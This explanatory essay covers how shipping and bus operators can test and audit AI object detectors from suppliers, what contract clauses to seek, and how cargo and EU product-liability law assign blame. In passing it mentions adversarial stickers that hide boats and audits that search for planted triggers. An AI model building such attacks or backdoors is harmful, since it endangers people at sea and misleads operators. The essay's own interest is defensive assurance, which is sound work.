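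Later work has examined what more limited access can achieve. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that probabilities let evaluators estimate performance more accurately than by sampling outputs. For instance, two detectors might each find all 20 kayaks with an alarm threshold of 0.50. If one gives them scores around 0.90 and the other around 0.55, the second is more likely to fail when the light gets slightly worse. Scores can mislead, though, as they did for the lidar detector whose confidence predicted its misses worse than guessing.

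An operator with full access to the training data that had inspected all 50,000 images would still have to test the finished model, for example with the kayak. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that developers can train many different models on the same data, and that these may differ greatly in accuracy and robustness.

An operator also knows things that the supplier doesn't. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026) proposes that a company using a closed language model should test the whole system around it, including the company's own rules, tools and procedures. On a ship, that would include the bridge display, the officer's other duties and the local yacht club's habits, none of which even full access to the network would reveal.

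### Why suppliers refuse, and what they can offer instead

Suppliers usually object to giving access, citing trade secrets, security or privacy. A competitor with the parameters could copy the product, and an attacker could use them to design a sticker that hides a boat from the system. Harbour video may show people's faces. The law sometimes supports suppliers. California's privacy act, for example, does not require businesses to reveal trade secrets in their risk assessments.

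None of these reasons justifies refusing everything. A table of misses by type of craft and time of day contains no faces and helps a competitor very little. An operator should ask the supplier which objection applies to each item, because the remedies differ.

Testing at the supplier's site addresses most concerns about copying, because the operator's expert works on the supplier's computers and leaves with results but no files. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts. They also describe a remote version, in which the auditor develops a test on a mock model and mock data, and the developer runs it on the real ones. An operator could use this to search for planted triggers without holding the model's parameters.

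The operator can also keep a sealed test set, a collection of its own labelled images that the supplier has never seen. Running the test on the ship's own hardware keeps the images secret. If the supplier runs it instead, the supplier could save the images or use a larger network than the one it sells. To check for a substituted network, the operator can rerun 50 randomly chosen images on the ship. If the supplier's answers differed from the installed detector's on 5% of images, this check would have a 92% chance of finding at least one difference.

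*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) offers a mathematical way to check a supplier's figures with fewer runs of the model. To catch an error of size g, an auditor needs a sample of about 1/g² cases but has to run the model on only about 1/g of them. For an error of one percentage point, that is roughly 10,000 images and 100 runs, ignoring constant factors. The saving is smaller than it looks for a ship, because collecting 10,000 labelled images is expensive and running a detector on them is not. In a more useful variant, the parties publicly select one sample, the model's owner evaluates it once, and later auditors each verify the results with about 1/g runs. Ten small shipping companies could then share a test set that none of them could afford alone, although it would no longer be sealed.

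An assessor bound by confidentiality can see what the supplier will not show its customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar arrangement for companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI, with some information open only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. It defines four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception, but nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels. A transport operator that receives an assessor's certificate should therefore ask what the assessor examined directly and what it accepted from the supplier without checking.

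### Clauses for the contract

An operator has the most influence before it signs. For the small-craft detector, the contract could include these terms:

- Data: the supplier provides counts of training and test images by condition, a list of sources and licences, and a hash for each version of the data.
- Testing: the operator may run its own images through the detector and see the scores. The supplier may not train on those images without permission.
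- Updates: the supplier installs nothing without notice, provides results for each type of craft, and keeps old versions in working order.
- Audit: an agreed assessor may examine the parameters and training data at the supplier's site once a year and after any serious accident. The operator receives the findings, including a list of anything the supplier refused to show.
- Incidents: the supplier reports similar failures on other customers' ships within a week.

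The clause on updates matters most after an accident. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) compares what different investigators can establish about the same failure. A company that uses another firm's model typically has the logs but not the parameters, so it can only partly reconstruct what happened. An outside regulator with access only to inputs and outputs has to draw weaker conclusions. If the supplier has changed the model without notice, both may be unable to reproduce the failure.

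The contract should also set how long each side keeps its records. Under the Hague Rules, the main international rules on cargo claims, a cargo owner normally has a year after delivery to sue. An operator that kept logs for only the MASS Code's 30 days might have deleted its best evidence before it is sued. The operator also needs a remedy if the supplier breaks these terms, such as the right to switch the detector off and stop paying for it.

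### What operators can get in practice

The terms that transport companies negotiate with their suppliers are mostly secret, but some arrangements are public. Yara Birkeland, a Norwegian electric container ship, is preparing for autonomous voyages supervised by Massterly, a company founded by the technology supplier Kongsberg and the shipping group Wilhelmsen. Joint ownership gives Wilhelmsen a way to learn from Kongsberg that an ordinary customer lacks. According to Carey (2026), in *Carriage of Goods and Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, a working paper from the National University of Singapore, Massterly became able in March 2026 to have one technician supervise three vessels at once. A small shipping company could hire such a service, but Massterly would then be able to observe the system more closely than its customer could.

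Small companies can more easily use a classification society. Carey notes that DNV launched class notations for autonomous shipping in January 2025. A class notation is an entry on a ship's certificate showing that the ship meets additional rules. A society can examine a product once for many customers, but a buyer still needs to know which version the society examined and for which waters.

BIMCO, an association of shipowners and other shipping companies, publishes a standard contract called AUTOSHIPMAN for hiring a manager to run an autonomous ship. Under its liability clause, which Carey quotes, the shipowner must prove that a loss resulted solely from negligence or deliberate wrongdoing by the manager or those working for it. Even then, the manager's liability is capped at ten times its annual fee unless it acted intentionally or recklessly. With an annual fee of $300,000, a shipowner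 under that cap could recover at most $3 million of a $13 million loss. An owner that signs this clause unchanged has more reason to negotiate for test results.

German law gives operators of road vehicles some of the logs. Since 2021 it has required the keeper of a driverless vehicle to store data such as position, speed, weather and the times when the system switched on, and the manufacturer must make this possible. The list does not include camera images, so a bus company could use the data to establish where its vehicle was when it hit a cyclist, but not what images its detector had received.

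Waymo had the testing company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance and its work with emergency services in 2025. The audit covered people and procedures, so it would not help anyone judge how well the cars detect pedestrians. Nvidia's Alpamayo models are much more open, and researchers could run them to test whether the models' explanations affected their driving. A small operator could obtain the same files, but would probably need to hire a university or laboratory to do anything useful with them.

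### The carrier's duty to provide a seaworthy ship

Most cargo claims at sea fall under the Hague Rules of 1924 or their amended version, the Hague-Visby Rules. Both require the carrier, the company that contracts to transport the goods, to exercise due diligence (reasonable care and skill) to make the ship seaworthy before and at the beginning of each voyage. In the small-craft example, the carrier is also the operator.

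The carrier cannot escape this duty, which lawyers call non-delegable, by giving the work to somebody else. In the *Muncaster Castle* case of 1961, a fitter employed by a reputable repair firm failed to tighten the nuts on some inspection covers, and water got in and damaged the cargo. The carrier could not have seen the mistake, but it was still liable because the fitter was doing the carrier's work of keeping the ship seaworthy.

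The UK Supreme Court applied the principle to navigation after the container ship *CMA CGM Libra* ran aground on leaving Xiamen, China, in May 2011. A notice on board warned that many depths outside the marked channel were less than the chart showed. The crew had not copied the warning onto the chart or into the passage plan, and the master left the channel. Salvage cost about $9.5 million. The shipowners claimed about $13 million from the cargo owners under general average, a rule that everyone with property on a voyage shares the cost of saving it. Owners of about 8% of the cargo refused to pay.

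Lord Hamblen (2021), in *Alize 1954 and another v Allianz Elementar Versicherungs AG and others*, ruled against the shipowners. The usual test of seaworthiness is whether a prudent owner who knew of the defect would have fixed it before the ship sailed, and the defective plan failed that test. The owners argued that they had done enough by providing a competent crew, the right charts and a proper system for planning. The court disagreed because the officers who wrote the plan were carrying out the owners' duty. The Rules excuse a carrier for its crew's negligent navigation, but not if a lack of due diligence had already made the ship unseaworthy and this caused the loss.

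### Does the duty cover mistakes in bought software?

A carrier's non-delegable duty generally does not make it responsible for a shipbuilder's hidden bad work, because the builder did that work before the ship came into the carrier's "orbit". From then on, the carrier must inspect the ship with care and skill and correct any defects it could reasonably discover. This limit could matter a great deal to companies that buy learned components.

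*Autonomous vessels*, by the retired judge Sir Richard Aikens, considers how the Hague-Visby Rules would apply to autonomous ships. Aikens suggested that if a computer produces a defective passage plan because of a fault in software the owner bought, the owner would not have breached its duty, since the fault arose before the ship came into the owner's orbit. In a speech printed in the Association of Average Adjusters' *Annual Report 2023* (2023), Sir Nigel Teare, who tried the *CMA CGM Libra* case, said this appeared to be correct. The dispute would then be about whether the owner should have discovered the fault by monitoring the software carefully, and Teare suspected that negligence in that monitoring would be hard to establish.

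That last prediction looks doubtful for a detector, because a few nights of staged approaches might reveal that it misses craft in the dark. Stevens, in *Carrier liability for unmanned ships*, takes due diligence to mean choosing systems carefully and appraising their reliability and robustness. If so, a carrier that had never tested its detector in the dark would struggle to defend itself. The burden of proof also helps the cargo owner. Once the owner has shown that the ship was unseaworthy and that this caused the loss, the carrier has to prove that it exercised due diligence.

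Updates further weaken the comparison with a shipbuilder. A supplier that retrains the detector while the ship is in service resembles the repair firm in the *Muncaster Castle* more than the yard that built the ship. If a court agreed, the carrier could be liable for the supplier's careless update even if the carrier could not have found the fault itself. *Seaworthiness and Autonomous Vessels* (Orford, 2021) raises the related problem that the owner may not be able to establish the condition of a system that keeps learning on board at any given moment. The duty applies before and at the start of a voyage, so a carrier whose coastal ship sails every day would have to consider the current version every day.

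Carey agrees that the duty is non-delegable and argues that it extends to remote operation centres. If a carrier hired another company to navigate from shore, that company's negligence in making the ship seaworthy would count as the carrier's own. The Rules excuse latent defects that due diligence could not discover, but Carey doubts that a software fault that makes the ship unseaworthy would qualify. She thinks the defence is more likely to succeed for cargo-handling software that does not affect seaworthiness, if the carrier has run diagnostic tests and kept the software up to date. She also reports the argument that nobody could reasonably expect a carrier to verify every line of a complex program.

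Carey and Teare differ more clearly on whether the carrier is liable when the computer makes a mistake. Teare distinguished a defect in the software from an error by the artificial intelligence, and suggested that a court might treat such an error like an officer's negligent navigation and excuse the carrier. Carey thinks this unlikely, because software is not a master, mariner or servant of the carrier. The distinction may also be impossible to draw for a learned component. If the detector misses one boat in five at night, it had that weakness before the ship left port and each missed boat is a result of it, so Carey's view fits that case better.

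Poor detection would not always make a ship unseaworthy. In the small-craft example, an officer keeps a lookout and steers, so the ship might be safe with the detector switched off. The result could be different if the company had reduced the night watch because it trusted the 98% claim. If the ship then hit an unlit fishing boat and seawater spoiled the cargo, the company would need to show why its trust was reasonable, and a sales brochure would be weak evidence. Carey expects courts to judge remote operation centres by the MASS Code, but the Code's general due diligence provision (10.5) does not specify how many trials are enough.

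These rules concern only the cargo. An injured kayaker or the owner of the fishing boat would have to rely on other law, such as negligence or product liability.

### Defective products on the road

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes it easier to bring a claim over a faulty learned component. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to put it into national law, while older vehicles remain under the previous rules. The Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it applies to ships' equipment as well as cars. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it was not careless, and the maker of a defective component can also be liable.

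An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but gets help with the evidence. Someone who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It must presume that the product was defective if:

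- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use

A separate presumption deals with technical complexity. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect, or its link to the damage, once the injured person shows that it is likely. A cyclist hit by a driverless bus would therefore not have to explain how the bus's neural network works. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with test results for cyclists in similar light.

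Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. They lose that defence if the defect came from an update under their control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The "orbit" argument at sea is almost the reverse, because there the date of the fault might protect the company that bought the software. Countries may also let a manufacturer argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

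A bus company that buys finished vehicles does not normally count as a manufacturer under the Directive, but it could if it substantially modifies a vehicle without the maker's approval. It may also be liable under national traffic law. In Germany, for instance, a vehicle's keeper is generally liable for injuries even when not at fault. The Directive does not apply in the United Kingdom, where future licensing rules under the Automated Vehicles Act may add duties for operators.

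The Directive gives the bus company no right to inspect the detector before an accident. If the company or its insurer compensates an injured passenger and takes over the passenger's claim, it can use the same rules on disclosure and presumptions against the manufacturer. The company may then see, for the first time, test results it could have asked for when it bought the bus. The Directive does not cover the company's own losses, such as a wrecked bus and weeks of cancelled services, so recovering them depends on the purchase contract and national law.
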